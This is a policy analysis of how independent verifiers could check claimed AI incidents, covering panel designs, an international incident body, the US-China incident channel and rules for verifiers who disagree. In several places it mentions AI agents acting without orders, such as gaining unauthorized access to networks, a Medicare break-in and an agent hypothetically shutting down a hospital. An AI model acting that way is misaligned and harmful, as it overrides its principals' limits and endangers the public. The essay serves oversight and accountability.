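A country could set up one national body and have outsiders review its work. This is the fastest design, and it would have suited the Hugging Face case, where the developer admitted responsibility and most of the evidence was in one country. The reviewers could repeat a sample of the analysis and publish their own view a few days later. But they would mostly see evidence the national body chose to collect. If the government had captured that body, the review might come too late to prevent an abusive order.

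Pairing the national body with a foreign or international one gives better protection against a country's own leaders, who cannot dismiss a foreign investigator. It also fits cases like Medicare, where the evidence was in two countries. The existing network of AI safety institutes could supply the partner. But governments would probably share less of their secret intelligence with it, and the partner's government might want a particular answer. Two verifiers also cannot form a majority when they disagree. If both had to confirm, they would recognize only 81 percent of real emergencies.

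A third possibility is a standing panel of perhaps 30 experts with security clearances, from which officials draw investigators at random when a claim arrives. A claimant would not know beforehand whom to pressure. If the claimant had nevertheless captured six of the 30, the chance that they would form a majority of a random team would be about 9 percent for a team of three and about 4 percent for a team of five. A claimant who could choose the team could guarantee that majority.

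Drawing lots helps only if the claimant did not choose the 30 candidates. Experts are scarce, and many have worked for the developers they would investigate, so a single country may not have 30 suitable people. A purely random draw could also produce three network specialists and nobody who can analyse an agent's transcript. Drawing one person from each specialty would avoid this but would make the draw more predictable.

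These designs can be combined. A national body and a foreign partner would both investigate from the first hour, starting from different evidence, while a third investigator drawn by lot followed the work and voted only if the first two disagreed. With the invented error rates, the first two would disagree about 18 percent of the time. The result would be the same as a majority vote of three, but would require one fewer full investigation.

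### Proposals for an international body

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI, with powers to inspect systems and require audits. More recent plans are much less ambitious. The Future Society recommends that multilateral institutions develop or encourage shared repositories of incidents, so that countries can spot patterns early. These repositories could help a verifier find the same agents in several places, as investigators did after the German wiki case. But a repository made up of companies' own reports would repeat any errors in them.

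The experts at The Future Society's session also described disagreements about what belongs in such a repository. Definitions of an incident differ on whether to require proven harm or include near misses, and on whether to cover only accidents or also deliberate misuse of a system that works as intended. Under a definition limited to accidents that caused harm, an international body might have received no report of GTG-1002, which was deliberate misuse, or of a break-in that did no damage.

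Britain takes over the G20 presidency in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree an AI "pact" on common standards at the leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarizes a Politico report, few people know what form the pact would take, and it would need support from both the United States and China. The pact could include an incident verifier, but there is no sign yet that it will.

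The experience of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suggests that governments can more easily accept a body that establishes what happened than one that says who was responsible. From 2014 its fact-finding mission in Syria investigated whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but it had no mandate to name the culprit. A joint body with the United Nations could name culprits from 2015, until Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in November 2017. In 2018 the OPCW's member states voted to let the organization identify culprits itself. An AI verifier's mandate should therefore not depend on the consent of any one country it might have to name.

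### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to tell each other about AI incidents, an idea that was by then three years old. When delegations discussed it in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Both governments became more interested in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos.

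The White House and Beijing each used one short sentence to announce "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House wrote "SI" (super intelligence) where Beijing wrote "AI". The quoted sentences do not define an incident, set a starting date or name the officials who would answer. A separate plan for regular talks about risks and benefits does include a date, November.

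Experts expect different thresholds for using the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare break-in would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Triolo adds that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such general federal rule, so US officials might learn of an incident too late to warn anyone.

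The channel would be most valuable when an American AI agent had attacked something in China without orders, or the reverse. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, argues that the target country might struggle to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline for such incidents. According to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, officials could use it to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

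If a government called an attack an accident, the other side would still have to decide whether to believe it, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government could reassure the other. The usual model for a US-China AI channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) traces to a 1987 agreement between Washington and Moscow. The two sides used such centres to notify each other about their weapons, but arms treaties also let inspectors check some of this information. Washington and Beijing have not announced any inspections to go with their AI channel.

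A verifier could partly fill that gap. If an American agent shut down a Chinese hospital, China would have the hospital's logs and an American company would have the transcripts. Washington could send hashes of the transcripts through the channel in the first hour. Experts from a country that both governments accepted, perhaps Singapore, could then compare the transcripts with the logs and report only whether anyone had told the agent to attack. Both governments might refuse, but they would have to decide while the hospital was still offline and one of them might be accusing the other of an act of war.

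Progress since September has been slow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange practices for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced they would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement does not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

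By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that the relationship can bear. If he is right, an international verifier with both countries as members is a long way off, and allied countries would do better to start without them.

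### When verifiers disagree

Some disagreements are only apparent. If one verifier reports that an attack on the grid was real and another that Model X was not involved, both can be right. Separate answers to the four questions avoid that confusion, but they create a problem when somebody has to combine them. Suppose an emergency order may continue only if Model X took part in the attack and the danger continues:

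| | Model X took part | The danger continues | Both conditions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verifier B | Yes | No | No |
| Verifier C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition, but only one verifier accepts both. A minister could defend the order by counting the votes in the first two columns, and the developer could attack it by counting those in the last. Legislators need to choose a rule before such a dispute arises. For an order that restricts a model, it seems safer to require that a majority of verifiers each accept every condition. Otherwise, the order could continue even though most verifiers think it is unjustified. Some real emergencies will fail this test, so the legislature should still be able to extend the order itself.

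Averaging the verifiers' probabilities is usually a mistake. If one verifier puts the chance that Model X was responsible at 90 percent and another at 20 percent, the average is 55 percent, which neither believes. The first may have read a transcript that the second hasn't seen. The verifiers should have a fixed period, perhaps 48 hours, to show each other their evidence, revise their estimates and say what they still disagree about. A verifier that refuses to show its evidence to other verifiers with the right clearances should lose its vote.

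Sharing evidence will not always settle a disagreement between verifiers. In 2021, US intelligence agencies published a divided assessment of where COVID-19 came from. Four agencies leaned towards natural exposure to an infected animal, one leaned towards a laboratory accident, and three could not decide. They needed early records and samples from Wuhan that none of them had, and adding another agency would not have supplied them. When AI verifiers remain divided, they should name the missing evidence and who holds it, which would put pressure on the developer or government withholding it.

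The government still has to decide what to do in the meantime. If the verifiers' estimates all fall above the threshold for an order, the order can continue even though the verifiers disagree about the details. If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, a reversible order that imposes little burden could get one short extension, while an order to close data centres or monitor all network traffic should lapse.

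The law should name in advance the verifiers whose findings count and have them publish in one document, including any dissents, to prevent a minister from quoting only the most favorable findings. Urgent warnings should be an exception. For example, if one verifier discovers that a stolen password still gives access to the substations' controls, it should tell the electricity company immediately, without waiting for the others to vote.
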